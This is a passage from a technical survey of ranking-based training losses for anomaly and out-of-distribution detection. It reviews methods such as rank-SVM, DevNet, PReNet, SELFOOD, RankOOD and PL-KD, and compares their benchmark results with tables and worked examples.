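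The rank sum rises by the same amount for every place that a normal point gains. Limnios and colleagues generalise it by dividing each rank by n + m + 1, applying a nondecreasing function φ, and summing the results. A place gained adds more where φ is steeper. With φ(u) = −log(1 − u) and five points ranked from the bottom, moving from rank 4 to rank 5 adds 0.69, while moving from rank 2 to rank 3 adds only 0.29. This choice emphasises the densest parts of the normal data. The Gaussian quantile function is steep at both ends, so it also emphasises the lowest-ranked normal points, which a threshold is likely to reject by mistake.

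After training, the method ranks new observations by score and flags a chosen number of the lowest. This suits an inspector who can check twenty machines a week, but it is less suitable for a system that has to decide about each input as it arrives.

### Ranks from nearest neighbours

Ranking can also work without noise. Qian, Root and colleagues (2014), in *A Rank-SVM Approach to Anomaly Detection*, build their pairs entirely from normal data, in four steps:

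1. For each training point, compute the average distance to its K nearest neighbours. A short distance indicates a high density.
2. Sort the points by this distance and divide them into three levels.
3. Pair points from different levels, and train a score with the pairwise hinge loss to put the point from the denser level higher. The model is a rank-SVM, a support vector machine that learns from pairs and adds a penalty on large weights.
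4. For a new point, find the share of training points that score no higher. If this share is at most α, declare an anomaly.

Using every pair caused overfitting and poor detection, so the method uses levels. If the three levels are equal in size, they remove only about a third of the pairs, but these are the pairs with the most similar distances, whose order is presumably least reliable.

If the learned order matches the density, the share in step 4 approaches the probability that a random normal point is at least as unusual as the new one. A threshold of α = 0.05 on this share then rejects about 5% of normal points, whatever the scale of the scores. Qian and colleagues prove that the accepted region converges to the smallest region containing a fraction 1 − α of the normal data.

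Their proof allows the plain hinge loss, which Gao and Zhou showed can give equal scores to inputs that should be ranked differently. Gao and Zhou's result concerns pairs that can appear in either order, because each input can be ID or OOD. In this proof, the distances fix the order of every pair, so no pair appears in both orders.

The older one-class SVM draws a single boundary around the normal data and needs retraining for each new false alarm rate. On 1,000 points from two overlapping clusters, its other contours were scaled copies of that boundary, while the rank-SVM's contours followed both peaks. Ranking new points directly by neighbour distance would require comparing each one with the whole training set, whereas the rank-SVM makes those comparisons once, during training.

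### Why uniform noise fails on images

Qian and colleagues note that measuring a region by its volume amounts to assuming that anomalies are uniformly distributed. That assumption may be reasonable for a handful of sensor readings, but it is a bad one for images.

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Even if the normal images covered 90% of the range of each value, they would fit in a box that takes up 0.9³⁰⁷² of the total volume, which is less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰, so in practice no uniform noise image would land near them. A network can reject such noise by checking whether neighbouring pixels resemble each other. Every training pair is then in the right order, and the loss provides almost no information about how to rank one real image against another.

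Learning the exact density would not solve the problem either. PixelCNN++, a likelihood model, tended to rank images of house numbers above images like those it was trained on. The OOD images a detector receives in use are mostly real pictures too, so real pictures are a much better reference than noise.

### One label for a whole video

Labelled anomalies help a detector learn what to look for, but labelling takes time. To mark a robbery in surveillance footage, someone has to find where it starts and ends. Labelling the whole video as containing a robbery is much quicker.

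Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, trained a detector on videos labelled only as normal or anomalous. They collected the UCF-Crime dataset, which has 1,900 videos totalling 128 hours. Half are normal, and half contain one of 13 kinds of event, such as burglary, fighting or a road accident. They used a form of multiple-instance learning, in which each label applies to a group of examples and a positive label means that at least one of them is positive.

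The method cuts each video into 32 segments and gives each segment a score. In an anomalous video, the segment with the lowest score is the likeliest to show the event. In a normal video, the lowest-scoring segment is the likeliest false alarm. The loss compares only these two. If their scores are s_A and s_N, it is

max(0, 1 − (s_N − s_A))

For example, if the segments of an anomalous video score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 and those of a normal one score 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, the loss compares 0.2 with 0.6 and equals 0.6. Two small extra terms push neighbouring segments of the anomalous video towards similar scores and most of its segments towards normal scores.

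Although this has the form of a pairwise ranking loss, it doesn't act like one. The network ends in a sigmoid, so every score lies between 0 and 1 and the difference s_N − s_A never reaches the margin of 1. The hinge is therefore never flat, and the loss always equals

(1 − s_N) + s_A

Each part depends on only one video, so it doesn't matter which videos are paired. The first part pushes the lowest-scoring segment of a normal video towards 1, and the second pushes the lowest-scoring segment of an anomalous video towards 0. In effect, this well-known ranking method trains scores towards absolute levels and adds a rule for choosing the segment.

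The test set had 150 normal and 140 anomalous videos, with the times of the events marked. The AUROC below is over individual frames.

| Method | Training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | Whole-video labels | 50.0% |
| Autoencoder | Normal videos | 50.6% |
| Dictionary of normal patterns | Normal videos | 65.5% |
| Lowest-segment loss alone | Whole-video labels | 74.4% |
| With the two extra terms | Whole-video labels | 75.4% |

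An autoencoder is trained to compress its input and reconstruct it, and a large reconstruction error suggests an anomaly. At a threshold of 0.5, the full method raised false alarms on 1.9% of the normal test footage, compared with 27.2% for the autoencoder. The full method missed a burglary in the dark and raised false alarms for insects in front of the lens and a crowd gathering to watch a relay race.

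The comparison shows that weak labels help when the loss selects a segment, but it doesn't test ranking against another loss on the same segments. All 13 kinds of event appear in both the training and test sets, so the comparison also doesn't show whether the detector would flag a new kind.

Newer methods score much higher than this. *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026) lists π-VAD at 90.3% on UCF-Crime. *Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) reaches 89.4% by combining two networks, one that responds to sudden changes and one that detects consistent meaning. Training them jointly gave only 86.2%, so how the networks are built and trained matters a good deal.

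The same detector has an average precision of 87.2% on XD-Violence, a set of 4,754 videos from films and the web. *VIDE* (2026), a detector that needs no training on such videos, reaches 86.8%, so video labels no longer give the large advantage on XD-Violence that they gave on UCF-Crime in 2018. On UCF-Crime, VIDE's average precision is only 43.3%.

### AUROC for groups

*Anomaly Detection with Inexact Labels* (Iwata, Toyoda and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same kind of label for tabular data. For example, an operator may know that a server failed between two and three o'clock but not which log entry shows the fault.

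They define the inexact AUROC as the probability that at least one member of a random labelled group scores below a random normal example. If B is the group and X the normal example, this is

P(min s(B) < s(X))

where min s(B) is the lowest score in the group. When every group has one member, it is the ordinary AUROC, apart from ties. Otherwise the two are not comparable. A detector that scores at random has an ordinary AUROC of 0.5, but with groups of five its inexact AUROC is 5/6, because the normal example has the lowest of the six scores only one time in six.

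The training objective combines a sigmoid ranking loss on the difference s(X) − min s(B), weighted by λ, with the reconstruction error of an autoencoder on normal data. An example's score is minus its reconstruction error, so the second part pulls the scores of normal examples towards zero. Unlike Sultani's method, this one really compares pairs, since the sigmoid of a difference doesn't split into separate terms for the two scores, but it also sets an absolute level for normal data.

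Iwata and colleagues used nine datasets, with ten groups of five examples for training and one anomaly in each group. The test labels were exact, and the table gives the ordinary AUROC averaged over the datasets.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ranking and reconstruction | 0.844 |
| The same, but treating all group members as anomalies | 0.812 |
| Reconstruction only | 0.808 |
| Random forest | 0.771 |
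| Ranking only | 0.665 |

Ranking alone did much worse than an autoencoder trained without anomaly labels. Ten groups are very little to learn from, and a flexible network can order them in many ways that fail on new data. Adding the same ranking loss to the reconstruction error raised the average by almost four points.

The gain was uneven. AUROC rose from 0.671 for the plain autoencoder to 0.895 on the Waveform dataset, but fell from 0.895 to 0.746 on Wilt, a dataset about diseased trees. Setting λ to zero would have given nearly the same model as the plain autoencoder, so the five groups reserved for choosing λ and the stopping point were probably too few.

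In a small artificial test, the normal data formed two clusters and the anomalies formed two more, only one of which appeared in training. Ranking alone had an AUROC of 0.905 and missed many anomalies in the new cluster. The autoencoder reached 0.919, mostly by catching the new cluster, but it missed some of the known anomalies. Combining the two methods raised the AUROC to 0.982. Ranking trained the detector to recognize the known type, while the reconstruction error still gave low scores to anything unfamiliar.

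### A fixed distance from normal

Pang, Shen and van den Hengel (2019), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Deviation Networks*, take the absolute route. Their method, DevNet, has a few individually labelled anomalies and a large unlabelled set, which it treats as normal. It draws 5,000 numbers from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, to represent the scores of normal data. Let z(x) be the number of standard deviations by which s(x) lies above the mean of this sample. The loss is

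|z(x)| for an unlabelled example, and max(0, 5 + z(x)) for a labelled anomaly

DevNet trains normal examples to score at a reference, the mean of 5,000 random draws from a standard normal distribution, and anomalies to score at least five standard deviations below it. That mean is typically within about 0.014 of zero, so in practice the targets are fixed at 0 for normal examples and −5 or lower for anomalies.

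According to Pang and colleagues, an advantage of this scale is that a user can choose a threshold from a table of the normal distribution, such as 1.96 standard deviations, which they describe as a 5% chance that the example is normal. The one-sided figure is 2.5%. More importantly, the loss pulls the scores of all normal examples towards zero but doesn't make them follow a normal distribution, so users still have to measure the real rate of false alarms on data.

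They tested DevNet on nine datasets with 7,200 to 619,000 records, including credit card fraud, network attacks and thyroid disease. Each had 30 labelled anomalies, and 2% of the unlabelled data were hidden anomalies. The averages were:

| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| DevNet | 0.916 | 0.574 |
| Deep SVDD, adapted to use labels | 0.888 | 0.473 |
| REPEN | 0.838 | 0.263 |
| Prototypical network | 0.750 | 0.270 |
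| Isolation forest | 0.708 | 0.140 |

Deep SVDD gathers normal data around a central point and pushes anomalies away. REPEN learns features for a distance-based detector, a prototypical network compares inputs with the average of each class, and an isolation forest uses no labels. None of the baselines trained its final score with a pairwise ranking loss. The gaps are much wider in average precision, with anomalies as the positive class, because anomalies are rare. Every network did worse as the share of hidden anomalies grew, but DevNet kept the highest average at shares up to 20%.

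### Predicting what kind of pair it is

*Deep Weakly-supervised Anomaly Detection* (Pang, Shen and colleagues, 2019) introduces the same group's next method, PReNet, which the paper's first version calls PRO. The method trains a network on pairs of examples to predict the kind of pair rather than which member should rank higher. With the signs flipped to match this reference, the target is −8 for two labelled anomalies, −4 for one labelled anomaly and one unlabelled example, and 0 for two unlabelled examples. The loss is the absolute difference between the prediction and the target.

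The network computes features for each member separately, and its last layer is linear. Its prediction for a pair (x, y) therefore has the form

f(x) + g(y) + b

PReNet trains on pairs, but it is an absolute method. Its prediction is the sum of f and g, not their difference, so adding 1 to both would raise every prediction by 2. The targets are also evenly spaced, so a network can meet all of them by making f and g each 4 lower for anomalies than for normal data.

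To score a new input, PReNet pairs it with 30 labelled anomalies and 30 unlabelled examples and averages the predictions. Each prediction is a sum of one term per member of the pair, so the average is (f(x) + g(x))/2 plus a number that depends only on the partners. If every input has the same partners, this number doesn't affect the ranking. Pang and colleagues credit the method's results partly to the interaction between the members of a pair, but this network has no term in which the two interact, so any benefit of pairing must come from its effect on training.

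Their experiments are more useful for this comparison than most because they include a ranking baseline. The baseline, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), comes from recommender systems. The version here uses a pairwise hinge to rank the unlabelled data above the labelled anomalies, and adds a term that keeps normal examples similar to their neighbours. The table gives averages over 12 datasets with 60 labelled anomalies each.

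| Method | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| PReNet | 0.923 | 0.583 |
| DevNet | 0.918 | 0.562 |
| Deep SVDD, adapted | 0.897 | 0.488 |
| BPR | 0.835 | 0.272 |
| Isolation forest | 0.656 | 0.135 |

PReNet and DevNet perform similarly, as expected, since both use fixed levels. BPR is far behind, especially in average precision, except on the fraud data, where its average precision was 0.678, almost equal to PReNet's 0.689. BPR also differs from the others in the neighbour term, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from ranking itself.

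The second experiment tested anomaly types that were absent from training. It used records of four kinds of network attack: denial of service, reconnaissance, backdoors and fuzzers, which send a program large amounts of random input. In each task, the test anomalies were of one kind, and the labelled anomalies came from one or more of the other three. Each test kind had seven possible combinations of the others, for a total of 28 tasks.

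PReNet again had the best average. Its average precision on the new types was 11% higher than DevNet's in relative terms, 17% higher than Deep SVDD's and 27% higher than BPR's. On the known types, it was 114% higher than BPR's. The datasets differ, so the two leads are not strictly comparable, but BPR's ranking objective trailed by much less on the new types.

BPR also beat PReNet on five of the 28 tasks, the five hardest. In four of them the new type was fuzzers. In the fifth, the labelled anomalies were all fuzzers and the new type was denial-of-service attacks. Pang and colleagues suspect that ranking leaves a wider margin between normal and anomalous data. Another possible reason is the neighbour term, which gives BPR information about normal data that doesn't depend on the labelled anomalies, much as reconstruction does in Iwata's method. An experiment with and without that term would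 distinguish between the two explanations.

### Tables in 2026

ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets, has become a standard test for anomaly detection in tabular data. *Universal Semantic Enhancement for Weakly Supervised Anomaly Detection on Tabular Data* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on 42 of ADBench's datasets, with only eight labelled anomalies in each. The table shows the average rank of six of the methods, where 1 is best.

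| Method | Rank by AUROC | Rank by average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' method | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| TabPFN | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| CatBoost | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| PReNet | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| DevNet | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Random forest | 6.4 | 6.6 |

Two general-purpose classifiers, TabPFN and CatBoost, now beat the methods that Pang and colleagues designed for this task. TabPFN is a network pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. It uses the labelled data as context and classifies new rows without further training. CatBoost builds a classifier from many small decision trees. On a dataset of bank marketing calls, DevNet's AUROC was 0.587 and CatBoost's was 0.874. In 2019, DevNet had reached 0.807 on data from the same source, with 30 labelled anomalies.

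The winning method combines TabPFN's features with an autoencoder's and trains a score on them. Its main loss is DevNet's without the random reference sample, so the target scores are still 0 for normal data and −5 or lower for anomalies. The method also blends anomalies with normal rows and gives each blend a proportional target, so a row that is 30% anomaly and 70% normal should score −1.5.

The order of the table depends more on features than on losses. DevNet's loss ranks about sixth with a small network trained on one dataset, and first with features from TabPFN. A version that joined the two sets of features and used only the DevNet-style loss already had an average AUROC of 0.917, and the later additions raised it to 0.931. Zhou and colleagues did not try a pairwise ranking loss on the same features. They also split the anomalies at random between training and test data, without holding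 out any type.

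## Ranking losses that need no outlier data

Qian and colleagues built their training pairs from normal data alone, ordering points by density. Several newer detectors for text and images also rank without outliers, but their order comes from class labels. Each is trained to strengthen an order among ID documents, images or classes, not to place ID examples above OOD ones. The hope is that OOD inputs will not fit that order.

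### Documents ordered by label

*SELFOOD* (Mekala, Samavedhi and colleagues, 2023) trains a text classifier by comparing documents with each other. Its loss requires every document with a given label to get a higher probability for that label than every document with a different label. For example, an article about sport must get a higher probability for "sport" than an article about art does. The loss doesn't require the sport article to get a higher probability for "sport" than for "art".

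An OOD document has none of the labels, so it should rank below the ID documents for each label. The detection score is MSP, the largest class probability.

Suppose document x has label l and document x′ has another label. The loss for the pair is

t · σ(t), where t = p(l | x′) − p(l | x)

and σ is the sigmoid. The function t · σ(t), known as SiLU, is a smooth version of max(0, t). Training adds up this loss over all such pairs in a batch of 16 documents.

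The aim is to avoid the overconfidence that cross-entropy encourages. Cross-entropy is −log p for the correct label, and p stays below 1 however large the logits become, so training can always lower the loss by making them larger. The loss max(0, t) reaches zero once a pair is in the right order. If the sport article gets 0.7 for "sport" and the art article gets 0.2, the loss is zero and the pair no longer affects training, whereas cross-entropy would keep pushing the 0.7 towards 1.

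Mekala and colleagues say that their loss also becomes zero once the order is right, but the SiLU version keeps falling as the gap widens. It is zero for a tie and −0.19 for the sport and art articles above. Its slope is 0.93 for the worst possible pair, 0.5 for a tie, 0.26 for the sport and art articles, and 0.07 for a pair that is as well separated as two probabilities can be. Training therefore still widens the gap in correctly ordered pairs, though only weakly.

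Training also uses only half of the gradient, lowering p(l | x′) while treating p(l | x) as a constant. This choice matters more than anything else in the method. The table shows results for BERT, a pretrained language model, with climate-related texts from the Clima dataset as ID data and *New York Times* articles as OOD data.

| Version of the loss | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Lower p(l given x′) only (SELFOOD) | 17.2% | 97.8% |
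| Raise p(l given x) only | 67.9% | 82.4% |
| Do both, as an ordinary pairwise loss does | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| SELFOOD without SiLU | 14.6% | 96.7% |

The ordinary pairwise loss did no better than chance. The last row is even harder to reconcile with the idea that ranking explains the results. Without SiLU, the loss is just t, and with half its gradient blocked, every pair pushes p(l | x′) down equally hard, regardless of the other document's probability. The loss no longer compares documents, yet AUROC falls by only about one point. It also falls by one point when the two datasets swap roles. Most of the benefit seems to come from lowering the probability of wrong labels.

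The main experiment used four datasets: *New York Times* articles, Yelp restaurant reviews, Clima, and the general questions in TREC. Each served as ID data with each of the other three as OOD data, which gives 12 combinations. These are the averages for BERT and for RoBERTa, a similar model.

| Model | Training | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 85.7% |
| BERT | SELFOOD | 12.2% | 97.2% |
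| RoBERTa | Cross-entropy | 40.6% | 89.2% |
| RoBERTa | SELFOOD | 27.2% | 88.0% |

With BERT, SELFOOD had a lower FPR95 in 11 of the 12 combinations, and it separated TREC questions perfectly from the other three datasets. With RoBERTa, its average AUROC was slightly lower than with cross-entropy. The largest drop, from 89.6% to 68.6%, came with Clima as ID data and news articles as OOD data.

Most of these combinations are far-OOD, since a restaurant review is very different from a news article. A harder test with BERT used *New York Times* articles as the ID data and other news text as the OOD data. FPR95 fell from 45.5% to zero on AG News but rose from 25.4% to 28.2% on 20 Newsgroups.

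SELFOOD also ruins the classifier. BERT's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 0.3% on the 26 *New York Times* topics and from 97.1% to 1.8% on TREC's six question types. Mekala and colleagues attribute this to the loss not comparing labels within a document. But random guessing would score higher than 0.3%, so the network must be avoiding the correct label. One likely reason is that the loss pushes down a document's probability for a label once for every other document in the batch with that label. Common labels get the most pushes, so probability can drift towards rare ones.

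SELFOOD's loss ranks documents by their probability for a given label, and a document should rank high for its own label. For 99.7% of the news articles, however, the largest probability belonged to a different label, so the detection score was not the probability that the loss was meant to raise above other documents'. This casts doubt on the explanation of why the detector works. It also means that anyone who uses SELFOOD needs a second model to classify documents.

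### Classes ordered within an image

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026) ranks classes instead of examples. When a classifier recognises a dog, it usually ranks a similar animal second and something like a truck last. It can also confidently label an OOD image "dog", but it is less likely to rank the other classes in the usual order.

The method first finds that order. Suppose there are three classes, dog, cat and truck, and an ordinary classifier has correctly recognised 100 training pictures of dogs. If "cat" came second in 80 of them and "truck" in 20, the typical order for dogs is dog, cat, truck. With more classes, the same class may be the most common at two different ranks. The method therefore solves an assignment problem, which assigns a different class to each rank so as to maximise the total of their frequencies at those ranks.

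A new network then learns to reproduce these orders. Its loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model of contests to more than two competitors. The model picks the winner with a softmax over all the classes, removes it, picks second place with a softmax over the rest, and so on. If zₖ is the logit of class k, the probability of the order π₁, π₂, …, π_K is

P(π) = ∏ᵢ exp(z_πᵢ) / Σ_{j ≥ i} exp(z_πⱼ)

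and the loss is −log P(π), where π is the typical order for the image's label. Here are two pictures that the network classifies as dogs:

| Picture | Dog | Cat | Truck | MSP | Probability of the order dog, cat, truck | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 × 0.73 = 0.62 | 0.48 |
| B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.84 × 0.27 = 0.23 | 1.48 |

MSP gives the two pictures the same score, but the typical order is almost three times as probable for A as for B. If B is a training picture of a dog, the loss raises its "cat" logit and lowers its "truck" logit.

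The first factor, 0.84, is the probability of the correct class, so its negative logarithm is ordinary cross-entropy. The other factors add a penalty that depends on the order of the remaining classes. Every factor depends only on differences between the logits of one picture. The loss is pointwise by the definitions used here, because it ranks classes and never compares the scores of two pictures.

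Like cross-entropy, the loss never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the gaps between class logits. After training on CIFAR-100, the logits of images predicted to be in one class averaged about 54 at the top rank and −58 at the bottom, while those of OOD images stayed near zero. The detector can therefore use the size of the logits as well as their order.

For datasets with 100 or 200 classes, training uses only the ten highest and ten lowest ranks, and adding more ranks worsened detection on CIFAR-100. The ranking loss leaves out the classes in the middle, and a separate cross-entropy term keeps the correct class ahead of them.

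### Measuring the departure from the usual order

At test time, the detector takes the image's predicted class and looks up its typical order. For the class expected at rank i, it computes

uᵢ = z_πᵢ / γ^rᵢ − Refᵢ

Here rᵢ is the number of ranks, from i downwards, at which the image's order differs from the typical one. The constant γ is at least 1, so mismatched ranks move the logits towards zero, where OOD logits tend to lie. The reference level Refᵢ is the 95th percentile of the logits at rank i among training images whose order is mostly correct. The score is a weighted sum of the logarithms of softmax(u).

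With γ = 1.1, reference levels of 4, 1 and 0, and equal weights, picture A, which has no wrong ranks, scores −3.59. Picture B, which has its second and third classes swapped, scores −4.98, so it looks less in-distribution, as intended.

Denipitiyage and colleagues fit the weights in this sum on validation data to separate ID from OOD images. RankOOD therefore trains its network without outliers but uses some OOD images to tune its score. Most of the improvement comes from the training rather than the tuned score. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and house numbers as OOD data, the new training loss cut MSP's FPR95 from 24.2% to 15.2%, and replacing MSP with the RankOOD score lowered FPR95 to 12.2%.

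The main result highlighted in the abstract is a 4.3% reduction in FPR95 on near-OOD data compared with Outlier Exposure, a baseline that trains on auxiliary outliers. The ID images came from ImageNet-200, called TinyImageNet in the paper, and the OOD images came from SSB-hard and NINCO. FPR95 fell from 52.3% to 50.1%, so the 4.3% is a relative reduction, and the absolute reduction is just over two percentage points.

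RankOOD's better result against a method trained with outliers is still notable, but it did not extend to the other near-OOD tests. Outlier Exposure had a lower FPR95 on both CIFAR-10 (19.8%, compared with 31.7% for RankOOD) and CIFAR-100 (30.7%, compared with 52.6%). On far-OOD data, RankOOD did better than Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 and worse on CIFAR-10. Averaged over all three datasets, RankOOD had the lowest near-OOD FPR95 of the methods without outliers, at 44.8%. CRAFT, an earlier method that also learns class orders, had 46.8%.

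Part of RankOOD's lead may come from longer training. It was trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet-200, whereas the OpenOOD benchmark's default is 90. In *Mining the Shadows*, a follow-up from November 2026, Denipitiyage and colleagues retrained RankOOD for 100 epochs. With its own score, the retrained model had a near-OOD FPR95 of 52.5%, about the same as Outlier Exposure.

### An order for each image

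The follow-up paper addresses a different weakness of RankOOD, which trains the network to rank the classes in the same order for every picture of a dog. Suppose one dog looks unusually like a fox, and the first classifier gives it probabilities of 70% for dog, 20% for fox, 8% for wolf and 2% for car. If wolf normally comes second for dogs, RankOOD trains the new network to rank wolf above fox for this picture, even though the first classifier gave fox a higher probability. This may explain why RankOOD lowers classification accuracy, which was 72.3% on CIFAR-100 in the 100-epoch runs, compared with 77.3% for cross-entropy.

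The proposed replacement, PL-KD, combines the Plackett–Luce model with knowledge distillation from an earlier network (the teacher) to a new one (the student). For each picture:

1. Draw an order of the classes from the Plackett–Luce model, using the teacher's probabilities.
2. Go down the order. At each rank, remove the classes already placed and rescale the teacher's and the student's remaining probabilities so that each set sums to one.
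3. Add the cross-entropy between the two sets to the loss.

For the fox-like dog, the most probable order starts with "dog". After "dog" is removed, the student's targets are 67% fox, 27% wolf and 7% car. Ordinary distillation compares the probabilities only once, with all classes present, so the other classes have a combined weight of 30%. If a student matches the teacher but swaps the probabilities of "fox" and "wolf", the ordinary distillation loss rises by 0.11 and the PL-KD loss by 0.45.

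PL-KD also uses a softmax temperature T, which divides the teacher's logits and, optionally, the student's. It affects the probability that one class ranks above another in the same way as the temperature of a pairwise ranking loss. In the example, the teacher's odds for "fox" above "wolf" are 20 to 8, or 2.5 to 1. At temperature T, they become 2.5 to the power 1/T. The probability that "fox" comes first is 71% at T = 1, 52% at T = 10 and 99.99% at T = 0.1.

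As the temperature T approaches zero, the teacher's order becomes certain and PL-KD turns into the RankOOD loss with a separate order for each image. This loss treats a slight preference like an overwhelming one and rewards a student that is more confident than its teacher. According to the follow-up paper, the temperature should ideally bring the teacher's probabilities as close as possible to the true ones. A grid search for the hyperparameters used FPR95 on validation sets with both ID and OOD images, so OOD data again influenced the detector without entering the training loss.

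The next table gives classification accuracy, then near-OOD FPR95 with LogitGap (the average gap between the largest logit and the others) as the score. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same design.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.1% / 61.3% | 77.3% / 54.7% | 86.4% / 54.8% |
| RankOOD | 94.1% / 36.4% | 72.3% / 59.5% | 84.7% / 54.2% |
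| Self-distillation | 94.9% / 31.3% | 77.5% / 54.5% | 86.6% / 54.2% |
| RankOOD, one order per image | 93.4% / 35.5% | 77.4% / 54.4% | 87.3% / 52.9% |
| PL-KD | 94.7% / 30.1% | 77.6% / 53.1% | 87.5% / 51.6% |

PL-KD recovers the accuracy that RankOOD lost and has the lowest FPR95 in each column. On CIFAR-10 it halves the error of cross-entropy, but so does plain self-distillation, and the ranking part adds only about one point. The ranking part adds a little more on ImageNet-200, though on far-OOD data for that dataset plain self-distillation did slightly better, with an FPR95 of 28.7% against 29.1% for PL-KD.

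The cross-entropy baseline on CIFAR-10 is also weaker than it needs to be. With MSP as the score, the same network has a near-OOD FPR95 of 48.2% instead of 61.3%. The choice of score matters even more for PL-KD. Its largest logit for CIFAR-10 images is around 30, compared with 9 for cross-entropy, so the highest class probabilities cluster just below 1. With MSP, PL-KD has a near-OOD FPR95 of 100%, although its AUROC is 87.6%.

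The follow-up paper analyses a simplified linear classifier that gives a reason to expect OOD images to break the order. Each ID image has some features specific to its class and others shared with related classes. An OOD image has a weakened copy of one class's specific features and none of the shared ones. On average, the classifier then ranks the other classes in the reverse of the usual order. The difference can be small compared with the noise, but self-distillation makes it stand out more.

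This result follows largely from the assumption that OOD images lack the shared features. That assumption is reasonable for a texture that resembles a dog's coat, but much less so for near-OOD data. If "wolf" isn't one of the classes, the model may well rank "dog" first, other animals next and "truck" last for a picture of a wolf, just as it would for a picture of a dog.

PL-KD can also be combined with training on outliers. Adding it to Outlier Exposure lowered near-OOD FPR95 from 20.1% to 19.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.3% to 29.5% on CIFAR-100. PL-KD alone had 30.1% and 53.1%, so the outliers helped far more than the class order did on these two datasets.

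### Four training losses on the same benchmark

The experiments so far were each designed to support a new method. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) instead compares four established losses, using the same network design, ResNet-18, and OpenOOD datasets for all of them. Each loss had five training runs, none of which used outliers.

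- Cross-entropy raises the probability of the correct class and ranks nothing across images.
- The prototype loss learns a central point for each class and pulls images towards the point of their own class and away from the others.
- The triplet loss ranks distances. For each image, an image of the same class must be closer than an image of another class, by a margin of 1.
- The average-precision loss ranks images. For each class, it puts images of that class above all other ID images by minimising one minus the average precision.

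The average-precision loss uses the same order as SELFOOD, but its classification accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of cross-entropy's on all three datasets. Ranking images by class therefore doesn't have to make the classifier much less accurate.

The table gives AUROC for near-OOD and then far-OOD data, with the average of all six figures in the last column.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | Average |
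|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2% / 91.0% | 80.9% / 80.5% | 83.5% / 91.2% | 85.9% |
| Average precision | 88.8% / 92.3% | 79.3% / 77.7% | 82.5% / 90.5% | 85.2% |
| Prototype | 87.9% / 91.3% | 80.0% / 79.9% | 80.8% / 89.7% | 84.9% |
| Triplet | 88.9% / 92.3% | 77.0% / 80.5% | 74.4% / 84.7% | 82.9% |

Cross-entropy was the most consistent, with the best results on both kinds of OOD data for ImageNet-200 and on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the two ranking losses were ahead by about half a point on near-OOD data and 1.3 points on far-OOD data. The triplet loss also had the highest far-OOD figure on CIFAR-100, but its lead of 0.04 points is much smaller than the variation between runs.

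The triplet loss's classification accuracy fell as the number of classes grew, from 93.6% on CIFAR-10 to 69.0% on CIFAR-100 and 68.1% on ImageNet-200. Cross-entropy reached 77.1% on CIFAR-100 and 86.7% on ImageNet-200. Genç and colleagues suggest that informative triplets are harder to find when there are many classes.

Each loss came with its own detection score, so the differences don't come from training alone. The triplet detector used the distance to the nearest training image, and the others used either MSP or the entropy of the class probabilities, which is high when the network is unsure. The average-precision loss fits its score rather poorly because it orders the images separately for each class. Adding a constant to every image's logit for "cat" would leave the loss unchanged but would change the entropy, which compares the classes within one image.

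None of the four losses received any information about OOD data, so these results are not evidence against pairwise training on ID and OOD examples, which learns from outliers. The average-precision loss, for example, ranks dogs above cats for the class "dog" and cats above dogs for the class "cat", but during training it never ranks either above an outlier. The results do suggest that a ranking objective brings no general advantage in OOD detection when it ranks only in-distribution examples.

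On the two CIFAR datasets, training on outliers affected near-OOD detection more than the choice among these four losses did. Outlier Exposure's AUROC was about six points higher than that of the best of the four on CIFAR-10 and seven points higher on CIFAR-100.

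## Which pairs to train on

A detector trained with auxiliary outliers can compare each outlier with every ID example. The 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a collection of 300,000 outliers make 15 billion pairs. The comparisons take little compute, since they need only 350,000 scores and one subtraction per pair. But both scores in a pair have to come from the same version of the network, so an exact gradient step would need a pass through all 350,000 images, and would then make every score out of date.

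### Pairs within a batch

The usual remedy is to draw a few ID images and a few outliers and compare only those. A batch of 64 ID images and 64 outliers needs 128 scores and gives 4,096 pairs. Every pair in the full collection is equally likely to be drawn, so the batch gradient equals the full gradient on average. One pass through the ID images covers 3.2 million pairs, about 0.02% of the total. The 4,096 pairs in a batch carry much less information than 4,096 independently drawn pairs would, because each image appears in 64 of them.

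Random batches work badly when one group is rare. If 1% of the training data are anomalies, more than half of all random batches of 64 contain no anomalies, and therefore no pairs of an anomaly and a normal example. In their benchmark of AUROC losses, Zhu and colleagues instead fixed the share of the rare class in each batch. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10 in which 10% of the training images were positive, raising that share to 50% increased AUROC with the squared loss from 86.4% to 88.6%. But on skin images with under 2% melanomas, a share of 5% gave an AUROC of 82.8%, compared with 80.9% for a share of 50%.

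### Training without forming pairs

The squared loss allows a different solution, because its average over all pairs splits, as described earlier, into two variances and (1 − a + b)², where a and b are the mean ID and outlier scores. The last term is still awkward, because squaring a batch's estimate of 1 − a + b gives a result that is too high on average. Ying, Wen and Lyu removed the square in 2016 by using the fact that, for any number c,

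c² = max over α of (2αc − α²)

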